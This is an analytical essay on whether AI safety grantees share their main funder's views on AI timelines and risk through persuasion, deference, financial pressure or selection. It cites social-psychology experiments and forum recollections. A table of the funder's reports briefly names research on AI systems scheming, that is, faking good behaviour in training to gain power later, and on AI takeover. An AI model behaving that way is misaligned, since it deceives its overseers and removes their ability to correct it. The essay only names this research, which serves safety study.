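# Persuasion and pressure as explanations of why AI safety grantees agree with their main funder

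## The main funder of AI safety work and the research it publishes

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and what developers and governments can do about it. Many people in the field work at non-profit organisations funded by philanthropic grants, and the largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Unlike most grant-makers, Open Philanthropy had its own staff do a good deal of research. Over about a decade, they published long analyses of when AI might transform the world and how likely that is to end in disaster. Many of its grantees (the people and organisations it funds) hold similar views on both questions. This may be because they read the arguments and found them good, or because people learn to agree with whoever pays their salaries.

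### Whose money it gives

The organisation began as a joint project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university philanthropy centre, that the couple worked with GiveWell instead of hiring foundation staff because they wanted research that other donors could use too. The project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

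For most of its history, the organisation worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). The new name was meant to mark a shift towards working with other donors. Its programmes became funds that outside donors can join, each with its own page and featured grants, while its mission, its way of choosing causes and its partnership with Good Ventures stayed the same. By the time it announced the change, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), chief executive Alexander Berger put total giving for 2025 at over $1 billion, with over $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures, so roughly four-fifths still came from Tuna and Moskovitz.

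The couple have also had financial ties to AI companies. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports a $30 million grant to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017 and a personal investment by Moskovitz in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. By November 2025 the Anthropic stake was worth an estimated $500 million. Tuna said they had moved it into a non-profit vehicle early that year, partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest.

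### How much of the field's money it supplies

The fullest public count of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small grant-making platform, keeps up to date. The amounts below are from the 1 November 2026 edition, and Manifund warns that many of them are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
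| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders together | about $32M | about $138M |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Both percentages are uncertain. The 2025 amount includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and without that money the share drops to about 67%. Manifund also notes that the funder's public database omits some very large grants, such as $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

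A Coefficient Giving job advertisement gave a figure of about $1 billion in 2026 for AI and biosecurity together. In September, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reported that the organisation was on track to commit over $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and field-building alone, up from $351 million in 2025 and $168 million in 2024. Some of these commitments cover more than one year, including over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, so the amount that reaches grantees within 2026 may be a good deal smaller.

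Manifund also warns that some dollars appear in more than one row. For example, Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants and has its own row. For a grantee seeking an independent funder, it matters more that Moskovitz's money also reaches other funders. He put up $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 main round. Until then, that fund had been the vehicle of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz also offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making platform. Moving those sums into the Coefficient Giving row would raise its 2026 share to about 56%. Longview Philanthropy, the second-largest funder in 2025, also had early operating support from Open Philanthropy.

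Some of the new money comes from elsewhere. The Astralis Foundation pools gifts from more than a dozen donors and refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years. Nvidia promised computing power, which it valued at $250 million, for British research on the safety of AI agents. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's guess, since the foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November.

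A much larger sum may follow. Anthropic listed its shares in the autumn of 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares before spring 2027. The founders can revoke their pledge, and its size depends on the share price, as Canelakes (2026) pointed out in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The new money also might not reduce one grant-maker's influence. Smith (2026) described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, and expected it to be one of the two main channels for the new wealth.

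The years before 2026 matter more to the dispute about grantees' opinions than 2026 does, because most of those opinions formed earlier. Someone who fell out with Open Philanthropy in those years had few other funders to apply to. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million in 2023, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave $5–6 million a year through 2024.

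### Timelines and probabilities of catastrophe

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition refers to AI's effect, so people can use the term without first agreeing on what counts as intelligence. A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. In 2016, Karnofsky argued that there was a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, which is one point on such a distribution. He could hold that view and still think transformative AI was more likely to arrive decades later. People often reduce a timeline to a single year, usually the median, which leaves out much of the information in the distribution.

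A timeline also means little unless the forecaster says which level of AI it refers to. Ajeya Cotra, for years one of Open Philanthropy's main AI researchers, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours about a panel where the moderator asked whether artificial general intelligence would more likely than not arrive by 2030. He defined it as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panellists raised their hands; Cotra did not. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she pressed some of them on this, they fell back on a much milder definition of artificial general intelligence. The first show of hands had therefore suggested a consensus that didn't exist, and comparing a grantee's date with the funder's can mislead in the same way.

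*Probabilities of AI catastrophe* are degrees of belief. Nobody can check them against past cases, since there are none. Many are also conditional. Cotra argued in 2022 that a takeover by AI was more likely than not if companies raced ahead in the most straightforward way and took no specific countermeasures, which is a weaker claim than that a takeover is more likely than not. To get from a conditional estimate to an overall one takes a multiplication:

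P(transformative AI by a given date, then catastrophe) = P(transformative AI by that date) × P(catastrophe, given that it arrives by then)

Suppose one person puts the first factor at 40% and the second at 10%, and another person reverses them. Both get an overall estimate of 4%, but they disagree about each factor and would probably want to fund different work.

### Why a grant-maker employed researchers

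Open Philanthropy chose causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much additional money would help. For lead poisoning, staff can measure the lead in people's blood. For AI, the number of people affected and the severity depend on when transformative AI will come and how dangerous it will be, and in 2015 there was no literature in which a grant-maker could look up the answer. The answer still affected where the money went. Berger told Smith that the original case rested on a low probability of a very large outcome, and the strength of such a case depends on how low the probability is.

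The choice of grants also depends on when transformative AI is expected. A programme that trains students is useful only if they have time to become researchers. Coefficient Giving now has a team that plans specifically for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams plan for a range of possible dates.

So the organisation assigned some of its staff to such questions directly, under the label "worldview investigations". It published the results, as was its habit at the time. In its early years it published notes from nearly every conversation its staff had with experts, and the "Open" in its name stood partly for that. The table lists the main pieces, most of them from a compilation that Open Philanthropy published in October 2024.

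| Author and year | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | Defines transformative AI and argues for a chance above 10% by 2036 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* | Estimates the brain's computing power by four methods |
| Cotra, 2020 | *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* | Estimates the computation needed to train transformative AI and when someone could afford it |
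| Davidson, 2021 | *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* | Forecasts AI from the record of other technologies, leaving technical detail aside |
| Davidson, 2021 | *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* | Finds it plausible that growth reaches ten times its usual 2% a year by 2100 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | The "most important century" series | Argues that AI could make this century the most important in human history |
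| Carlsmith, 2021; shorter version 2023 | *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | Examines whether AI systems might seek power over humans |
| Cotra, 2022 | *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* | Argues that the simplest way of building such systems probably ends in a takeover |
| Davidson, 2023 | *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* | Asks how long AI takes to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them |
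| Carlsmith, 2023 | *Scheming AIs* | Asks whether AI systems will fake good behaviour in training to gain power later |

In a disclaimer, the staff wrote that the pieces in the compilation do not represent an "institutional view" on AI, because no such view exists and both staff and grantees often disagree about these matters. This limited claim is believable, since an organisation can pay for a report without its managers agreeing with it, and Berger says he long doubted that AI work was as important as his colleagues thought.

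Still, applicants had reason to read these reports as more than private opinion. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for many years. Cotra, who wrote the field's best-known timeline report, led its technical AI safety grant-making in 2024. A disclaimer can't fully separate those roles for someone who needs a grant.

All four authors have since left. Karnofsky left in 2024, and EA Crux Project's *Holden Karnofsky*, an entry in an unofficial wiki, dates his move to Anthropic to 2025. Joe Carlsmith, Cotra and Tom Davidson left in 2025. Berger was sorry to lose them. He named two good places for such work: Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson has since published, and METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own. He did not say who had gone where. He also wrote that Coefficient Giving might rebuild a research team with the narrower job of turning outside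 research into spending plans.

By then the reports had circulated for years among people who depended on the organisation that paid for them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, receives funding from Coefficient Giving and studies questions that Cotra and Davidson worked on as members of the funder's staff. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's grant-makers recommended $68 million for Epoch over three years, more than double the funder's support over the previous four. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. If a grantee in that position agrees with the funder about when transformative AI will come, the agreement could reflect the staff's arguments or only their funding.

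## Persuasion, deference, pressure and selection defined

Suppose a grantee says transformative AI could well arrive within twenty years, and her funder's staff said so before she did. The explanation is *persuasion* if she read their reasons and found them good. It is *deference* if she adopted the view because of who holds it, without checking the reasons. It is *pressure* if she holds the view, or only voices it, because she thinks her funding depends on it, even if nobody asked her to agree. It is *selection* if the funder picked her because she already agreed.

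### Two imagined changes

Each of these explanations is a causal claim, so it implies something about what the grantee would have believed in other circumstances. One test is whether the grantee would still hold the view if the funder had published the same report but had no grants to give, like a university department. Another is whether the grantee would still hold it if the funder had announced the same conclusion and made the same grants but never published its reasons.

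Taking away the money must mean taking away only the grantee's hope of a grant. Open Philanthropy's money paid for the reports as well as the grants, so taking away everything it bought would take away the argument too. Taking away the argument must still leave the conclusion public under the funder's name, because otherwise the grantee would have nothing to defer to.

| | Would hold the view without the argument | Would not hold the view without the argument |
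|---|---|---|
| **Would hold it without the money** | Earlier agreement, or deference to the funder's reputation | Persuasion |
| **Would not hold it without the money** | Pressure, or deference to the funder's wealth | Mixed cases: the grant led the person to read the argument, or made the person want it to be right |

Persuasion and pressure fall in opposite corners, as they should, but the other two corners are less clear-cut. Someone who formed her opinion years before she heard of the funder would keep it whatever happened to the money or the report, and so would someone who simply trusts the funder's judgement. If the funder had kept its opinion to itself, only the first person would still hold that view.

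Testing for pressure requires applying the test to both what the person believes and what she says. When a grantee keeps her doubts to herself, the money changes only her public statements, not her beliefs.

Selection is not in the table because the table sorts people by why they believe something, and selection changes who is in the group without changing what anyone believes. A student might read one of the funder's reports, find it convincing, apply for a grant and get it because the grant-maker liked how she thought. The report persuaded her before the funder selected her, so the money didn't cause her belief, but it did affect the proportion of grantees who share it. The test for selection is whether the same people would be working in the field if the funder had ignored their outlook.

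### Whether a view lasts

Nobody can rerun a researcher's career without the grant, so we need something observable to substitute for the imagined changes. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman offered one while studying why only some people who go along with a message come to believe it. *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958) distinguished three ways of accepting influence.

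*Compliance* means going along with someone to get a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment. Kelman's *Processes of Opinion Change* (1961) gives the example of a person who expresses only "correct" opinions so as not to lose a government job. *Identification* means adopting a view because it belongs to a relationship or role that is part of one's self-image. A newcomer to a profession who picks up the attitudes of an admired senior colleague does believe them, but the belief depends on the relationship. *Internalisation* means accepting a view because its content fits one's own values. Kelman predicted that opinions adopted in these three ways would develop differently over time.

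| Process | When the person expresses the view | When the person drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | When the influential party is watching or is likely to find out | When it no longer brings rewards |
| Identification | When the relationship or role is on the person's mind | When the relationship no longer satisfies |
| Internalisation | Whenever the subject bears on the person's values | When it no longer serves those values |

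Kelman tested part of this on Black college freshmen, who heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker appeared to control things the students needed, another appeared attractive, as someone they would want a connection with, and a third appeared credible. The fourth, for comparison, had little of any of these qualities. The students then filled in three questionnaires, one when the speaker was on their minds and could find out their answers, one when he was on their minds but could not find out, and one when neither was true. Kelman (2006) reports in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* that the results matched his predictions. The speaker with control over resources changed the students' answers only when he could find out what they were. The attractive speaker's influence depended on the students having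 him in mind, and the credible speaker's influence depended on neither condition.

A recorded interview differs greatly from several years on a salary paid by a funder, and Kelman warned that the three processes rarely occur in pure form. Still, each should look different in grantees. A grantee who is only complying should give different answers in an anonymous survey. One who identifies with the funder's circle should drift away from its views after moving to another field with other colleagues. Neither anonymity nor a change of field should make much difference to a grantee who has internalised the views.

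The end of a grant is a weaker test of pressure than it seems, because a former grantee may still be under surveillance. Kelman counted a person as under surveillance whenever the influential party was likely to find out what the person said or did, and when one organisation supplies most of a field's money, a former grantee is usually a future applicant. To escape surveillance, she would have to answer anonymously, find an independent funder or leave the field. If she leaves and then changes her mind, the cause may be new evidence rather than the end of pressure.

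Kelman proposed another sign, which doesn't depend on waiting. People who internalise a view adapt it. They take some of an expert's recommendations and alter others, so their version tends to be idiosyncratic and flexible, while views that come from identification tend to be stereotyped and to have little connection with the person's other beliefs. A persuaded grantee should therefore be able to say where she departs from the report, perhaps by rejecting one assumption or putting her own numbers into the calculation. (This works better in one direction than the other. Someone who repeats a report word for word may just think it is right.)

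Kelman's categories don't exactly match the four causes of agreement. Compliance is one form of pressure. Deference covers two cases. If a grantee adopts a view because its author probably knows the truth, Kelman would put her near internalisation, and if she adopts it in order to belong, he would call it identification. Internalisation is also broader than persuasion. Kelman refused to equate it with rationality, and gave the example of an authoritarian person who adopts racist attitudes because they fit a paranoid picture of the world. A person can therefore hold a view in private, and keep it after the relationship ends, without ever having weighed the reasons properly.

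### An institution with both kinds of power

*The Bases of Social Power* (1959), by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, distinguishes *reward power*, the influence that comes from being able to give people what they want, from *expert power*, the influence that comes from a reputation for knowledge. Kelman drew a similar distinction between "means control" and "credibility". Means control is the ability to supply or withhold what someone needs to reach their goals, and in his scheme it leads to compliance. Credibility leads to internalisation, and it depends on whether people think the speaker is likely to know the truth and to tell it.

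In his experiment, Kelman could give each kind of power to a different speaker. Open Philanthropy had both expertise and control over funding, sometimes in one person. Ajeya Cotra, for example, was both a forecaster and a grant-maker. A researcher who agreed with her about timelines in 2024 was agreeing with an expert who could also influence his income, and we can't tell from his agreement alone which mattered to him.

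Grant-makers' sincere statements that they don't mind disagreement are weak evidence that grantees feel no pressure. Kelman's account of compliance covers people who do what they *think* the other party wants, and he allowed that a person's position alone can create the impression of control. Pressure can therefore exist without anyone applying it. This also makes pressure easy to allege and hard to disprove, which is a good reason to require signs of it, such as a gap between public and private opinion.

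The two kinds of power can also strengthen each other. Kelman listed like-mindedness and the lack of a vested interest among the things that make a speaker trustworthy. On his account, a funder that picks like-minded people will be more credible to its grantees than to anyone else, even before it publishes anything.

### Three grantees

A researcher who had never thought about AI timelines might read a report on them only because his new grant-funded job required it, and find it convincing after a month. He needed both the money and the argument to reach this view, so he belongs in the bottom right corner of the table. He was still persuaded, because the money led him to read the report but its reasons convinced him. People hear of most good arguments through accidents of employment or acquaintance, and if that ruled out persuasion, hardly anyone would count as persuaded. One-sided reading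 could count against him, though. If the grant led him to the funder's report and never to its critics, he judged the evidence fairly but saw only part of it.

A grantee who read only the summary, and trusts the author because the institution is rich and respected, is showing deference. Respect can rest on relevant evidence, such as the institution's careful research on other subjects. Wealth is hardly evidence about AI, except that it pays for staff time and outside reviewers. If he would still trust the institution after it ran out of money, he is deferring to its reputation. If he wouldn't, the table puts him in the same place as the grantee under pressure, although he isn't afraid or pretending. An anonymous questionnaire would distinguish them, because he would give the same answer there as in public.

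A third grantee writes in her applications that transformative AI may come soon, but tells friends that she would bet against it. Her statements are the plainest case of pressure. In a milder case, which is probably harder to spot, a grantee never asserts the funder's view but works on projects that presuppose it and keeps quiet when colleagues discuss it. An outsider would count both grantees as agreeing.

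Kelman's doctoral research suggests why such doubts can last. Seventh-grade pupils heard a talk about comic books that contradicted their opinions, then wrote essays on the subject. Some were strongly encouraged to support the speaker, partly by an attractive, guaranteed reward, while others had much more freedom. Kelman recounts that the strongly encouraged pupils conformed more in their essays, but the freer pupils changed their minds more, even among those whose essays disagreed with the speaker. On this evidence, a funder that openly paid for conclusions would get a lot of insincere agreement. A funder that leaves its grantees free to write what they like has more chance of changing what they believe, whether for good reasons or bad ones.

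### The grantee who wanted it to be true

The hardest case is a researcher who has given up a promising career in another field for a two-year grant in AI safety. If transformative AI is a century away, she has probably made a mistake. She reads a long report arguing that it will probably arrive within decades, follows each step, checks some of the references and is convinced. She would say so anonymously, and would still say so after the grant ran out. But if her livelihood had depended on the opposite conclusion, she would have found the same report weak. This is *motivated reasoning*, which means sincerely finding an argument better because its conclusion suits one's interests.

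She passes all of Kelman's tests for internalisation. When someone asks why she believes it, she gives the report's reasons. Like the man who opened the report because of his grant, she needed both the money and the argument to form her belief, so the two imagined changes don't distinguish her from him. If persuasion only means that the reasons produced the belief, she was persuaded, and the money affected her belief through those reasons. Her case doesn't fit an account that treats persuasion and money as rival explanations.

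Third, suppose the grant and the quality of the argument were the same, but the report had found transformative AI very unlikely this century. The man who read it because of his job would have accepted that too. The woman would have looked for a flaw, and a long report full of rough estimates always has one.

The difference is therefore a matter of degree. Let *e* be the weight an impartial reader would give the argument, *b* the extra weight her wish adds, and *t* the weight needed to convince her.

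- If *e* ≥ *t*, the argument would have convinced her anyway. Her bias is real but changed nothing.
- If *e* < *t* ≤ *e* + *b*, she believes the conclusion only because she wanted to.
- If *e* + *b* < *t*, she remains unconvinced in spite of her wish.

Two grantees with the same bias can fall into different categories, depending on how good the argument is. So showing that a group's members had an interest in agreeing isn't enough to show that money produced their agreement. One also needs some idea of how convincing the argument would be to people with no such interest, and the best evidence for that is how outsiders reacted to it.

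The wish may not come from the funder. Someone who has built a career on AI safety has reason to want the subject to matter, whichever foundation pays her, and so does an unpaid enthusiast. People also have wishes that run the other way, since few want a catastrophe to be likely, and a researcher with young children may hope for long timelines. Most of these motives would remain if one funder's money were taken away.

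### How large the effect is in experiments

Measuring this kind of bias requires people whose interest in a conclusion is unrelated to their prior beliefs. Competitive debaters meet this requirement because organisers randomly assign them to argue for or against a motion. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters on 19 motions at four international tournaments, two in person and two online. The debaters learned the motion and their side, then prepared for 15 minutes. They answered questions just before they began to speak and again after the hour-long debate.

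Some questions were about factual claims that would help one side if true. For a motion on free movement in the European Union, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated the chance that teams arguing their side in the other rooms would win, so that confidence in their own skill would not affect the answer. More accurate answers raised their chance of winning a cash prize. The debaters also divided money between a neutral charity and one that favoured a side of the motion.

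After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for the motion rated facts that helped their side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident in their side's case. Both gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. There was no clear effect on the charities before the debate, though a small one appeared afterwards.

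The debate itself did little to correct the bias. Debaters came out with more arguments for the other side, but the gap in factual beliefs narrowed only to 5 points, and the gap in confidence was 8 points. Neither change was statistically significant. The day after the online tournaments ended, about 80% of the post-debate effect on factual beliefs remained. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. Debaters with above-median experience showed less than half as much bias about facts as the others (roughly 4 points against 10), but just as much in their confidence. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked the judges to predict the results, the judges slightly overestimated the bias, so a community can know about this bias and still have it.

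Laboratory studies of bargaining usually find larger effects. In a 1995 study by Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of subjects took opposite sides in a fictitious lawsuit, read the case materials, and estimated a fair settlement and the judge's award. Some knew their side before they read the materials, and others learned it only afterwards. Knowing beforehand pushed the two sides' estimates apart by about one standard deviation, according to figures that Schwardmann and colleagues compiled. An exact replication in 2019 found an effect roughly half as large, 0.65 standard deviations for the fair settlement and 0.39 for the judge's decision. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) concluded from several such experiments that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information, and they reported related evidence from real negotiations between teachers' unions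 and school boards in Pennsylvania. In the experiments in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein 1992), negotiators with more self-serving ideas of fairness had longer strikes, which cost both sides money.

In the lawsuit experiment, some subjects read the case before learning which side they were on, and others read it afterward. Grantees differ in a similar way, since some read the funder's reports before they had any stake in the field and others read them in their first month on a grant. The dates when a grantee read the reports and first applied for a grant are therefore better evidence of why she agreed than her own account.

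Paid advisers resemble grantees even more closely, since their interest is money. Zhuoqiong Chen and Tobias Gesche ran a financial advice game in 2017 with 99 laboratory subjects, some of whom earned a commission for recommending a particular asset. The advisers later chose whether to buy the asset themselves. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, the commission raised the share who bought it by 17 percentage points, or 1.15 standard deviations. Advisers who were only pretending to like the asset would not have bought it. Something similar seems to happen outside the laboratory. Other researchers have found that financial advisers privately invest in the underperforming funds they earn commissions for selling.

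### From debaters and advisers to readers of long reports

None of these people spent weeks on a technical report about a question no one will be able to settle for decades. Some of the differences suggest that grantees should be less biased than debaters. Nobody tells a grantee which side to take, her reputation partly depends on good judgement, and she has time to notice her mistakes. But time also lets her build a better case for what she already wants to believe. On average, debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for 14% of the bias in factual beliefs and 44% of the bias in confidence. Grantees also write applications and recruit colleagues, so they spend much of their working life arguing that the subject matters.

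Larger prizes didn't clearly help the debaters, even though the prizes depended on facts that someone could look up, which nobody can do for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The debaters' stake lasted for one debate, while a grantee's lasts for years, and Schwardmann and colleagues left the effect of long-run stakes to future research. The bias also varied a good deal between motions, so applying any single figure to AI would be rash.

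Suppose the effect did carry over at the same size. The seven-point gap is between people on opposite sides, and comparison with the neutral judges suggests that both sides moved about equally, so each moved by 3 or 4 points. A shift that small wouldn't turn a sceptic into a believer in one step, but it could matter more in an argument with many steps. If an impartial reader gives each of six premises a probability of 60%, the conclusion gets 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. A reader who puts each premise 3.5 points higher gets 6.6%, which is two-fifths higher, even though each shift is too small for her to notice. The much larger effects in the advice experiments could distort the conclusion severely.

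These experiments measure averages and can't identify who is biased. With a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation and normally distributed answers, a randomly chosen debater for the motion would give a more favourable answer than a randomly chosen opponent only about 57% of the time. Detecting the effect took hundreds of debaters and random assignment. No one assigns AI safety grants at random, so a grantee's agreement with the funder is, alone, very poor evidence that she reasoned badly.

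### A consensus that changes without anyone changing their mind

Suppose 100 people apply to work on AI safety, and 30 of them share the funder's outlook. The funder supports 20 of those 30 and 10 of the other 70. Two-thirds of the grantees then agree with the funder, compared with 30% of the applicants, even though nobody has changed their mind. This can happen without the funder asking about anyone's opinions. It may prefer projects it considers important, and people who think AI is dangerous propose more of those. Applicants also select themselves, since people who don't expect AI to cause harm seldom apply for money to prevent it.

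Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, studied this possibility in industry-funded science. Using a formal model and cases from the history of medicine, they argued that industry funding can bias a whole community without corrupting any individual researcher, though critics usually ask about corruption. Their argument requires that researchers use different methods, so that a company can find some whose honest work tends to favour its product. It also requires that the community reward merit, so that the researchers who get the money, and can therefore produce more, also gain standing and influence. In this account, diversity helps to create bias by giving the company researchers to choose from. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, note that philosophers of science have often valued diversity as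 a protection against bias.

A philanthropic funder has no drug to sell, but selection requires only that a funder have a steady preference. Most of the tests above would also fail to detect it, because selected grantees say the same things in private as in public, would keep their views if the grant ended, and may have reasoned without bias. The evidence for selection is that grantees agreed with the funder before it funded them, and that other people are missing from the field. A survey of grantees will never reach those people.

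Holman and Bruner concluded that independent funding, the obvious remedy, makes the bias worse without further restrictions. This might happen in AI safety. A new funder with no opinion about AI would probably look for applicants with good publications and experience running a team, and for most of the past decade the people who could acquire those were the ones Open Philanthropy had chosen to support.

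## The argument that grantees were persuaded, and the charge that they were pressed

The argument that Open Philanthropy's research convinced its grantees has six premises, some of which could be true even if others are false.

1. Grantees share the funder's views about when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. This would be wrong if grantees' estimates were as scattered as everyone else's, or if the funder's own staff disagreed so much that there was no view to share.
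2. The funder published its reasons. Evidence that staff or their advisers relied on important arguments they kept private would count against this.
3. Grantees examined those reasons, and the reasons moved them. It would count against this if grantees held the same views before the reports came out, or couldn't explain how a report reaches its conclusion.
4. They would hold the views without the money. Answers that change under anonymity, or once a grantee no longer needs the funder, would count against this.
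5. People who disagreed could say so without loss. The observation to look for is a dissenter who lost a grant that a similar applicant with the approved opinion received.
6. Agreement reached in this way is evidence that the views are right. It would be poor evidence if grantees overlooked mistakes in the reports that outsiders caught.

Premise 4 can hold while premise 5 fails, if most grantees are sincerely convinced and a few doubters keep quiet. Grantees would then appear to agree more than they do. Premise 4 can also hold while premise 3 fails, as when a grantee defers to the funder's reputation.

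### What staff told an applicant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asked people who knew OpenPhil to correct his account of its history. He posted the request on 20 December on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, and on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

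In Yudkowsky's account, the beliefs that controlled Open Philanthropy's money until ChatGPT came out in November 2022 were that the median date for human-level AI was 30 or more years away and that the chance of "utter AI ruin" was 10% or less. He thinks both were far too mild, so the pressure he alleges would have pushed grantees towards complacency. Someone who thinks the field exaggerates the danger would make the opposite charge, that the funder paid people to be afraid. In principle, a funder with a middling view could do both, pushing pessimists to worry less and sceptics to worry more.

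His most specific evidence is a conversation in which he recalls staff telling him in person that Cotra's timeline report and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI represented the organisation's view. By his account, they said that views like these would determine MIRI's chances of funding, so MIRI should address those premises if it wanted a grant.

This is the recollection of an interested party, since his institute wanted the money. He gave no names or date, so outsiders can't check it, although the staff concerned could confirm or deny it. It bears mainly on premise 5, and even if his memory is exact, his account is ambiguous. Fundraisers often address a premise without accepting it, for example by showing that a project would be worth funding even if AI is 30 years away. But accepting a premise is easier than spending half an application arguing with the person who will decide whether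 to fund it.

The conversation is weaker evidence against premise 4, because Yudkowsky didn't come to share the funder's opinions. He says he saw the funder as a lost cause and didn't engage with it much, though MIRI received money from it. If other dissenters also engaged little with the funder, the result was selection.

Other applicants could have reached the same conclusion without a private conversation. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog review of Cotra's report, said the report was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

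### An employee who would not say

One of the longest LessWrong replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* came from a former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy funded. The researcher accepted part of Yudkowsky's account, agreeing that a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarised what Open Philanthropy believed around 2020, though the summary left out "tons of detail". The researcher claimed some knowledge of this beyond the public documents.

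But the researcher denied that the funder wanted grantees to conform. While at CHAI, the researcher asked someone from Open Philanthropy what they believed about a question, and the person declined to answer because they didn't want grantees to "overfit" to the funder's beliefs. (In machine learning, a model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.) The researcher found this frustrating and argued that people at CHAI had strong opinions of their own and wouldn't adopt someone else's without question.

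This too is a recollection of one conversation with an unnamed employee. The researcher who recalls it is not neutral, since they worked at a grantee, still put the chance of ruin fairly low, and think Open Philanthropy's record on timelines looks great in retrospect. But it is a first-hand account of an employee trying to protect premise 5, and it shows that at least one person at the funder considered conformity a real danger. Staying silent in a meeting has limited effect, though, when colleagues' estimates are on the organisation's website.

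The two recollections don't contradict each other, since they may concern different employees, years and stages of an application. If both are accurate, the funder had no consistent practice, and what a grantee learned about its preferred opinions depended on whom they talked to.

The former CHAI researcher accepted that some communities deferred a lot to Open Philanthropy, but guessed that this was due more to its reputation for good thinking than to its ability to direct funding. The researcher compared it with the "ton of deference" that Yudkowsky gets from the LessWrong community for similar reasons. Yudkowsky is not a major grant-maker. If he can get people to adopt his views because they trust him, Open Philanthropy could presumably have done the same without its money, though the comparison doesn't show how much the money added.

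This defence of the persuasion argument, though, supports premise 4 by giving up part of premise 3. The researcher also thought that both communities underestimate how much they defer. If so, a grantee's assurance that she weighed the arguments is weaker evidence that she did, and that includes the assurance about CHAI's strong opinions.

### Funding for futures the funder thought unlikely

Other replies in the LessWrong thread disputed that the headline estimates had controlled the grants at all. One commenter had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than 30 years and 10%. The commenter said that many staff held such views themselves, and that many also thought grants could do the most good in those scenarios.

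The second reason would apply even to staff who accepted the 30-year median. Suppose a grant-maker gives a 20% probability to transformative AI within 15 years and 80% to a later date, but thinks a dollar spent now does five times as much good in the early case, because other people will have time to deal with the late one. The early case then counts for 0.2 × 5 = 1 and the late case for 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so she prefers projects for the early case even though she considers it unlikely. A researcher who puts the early case at 60% would propose the same projects, so disagreeing with her about dates would not hurt his chances of a grant.

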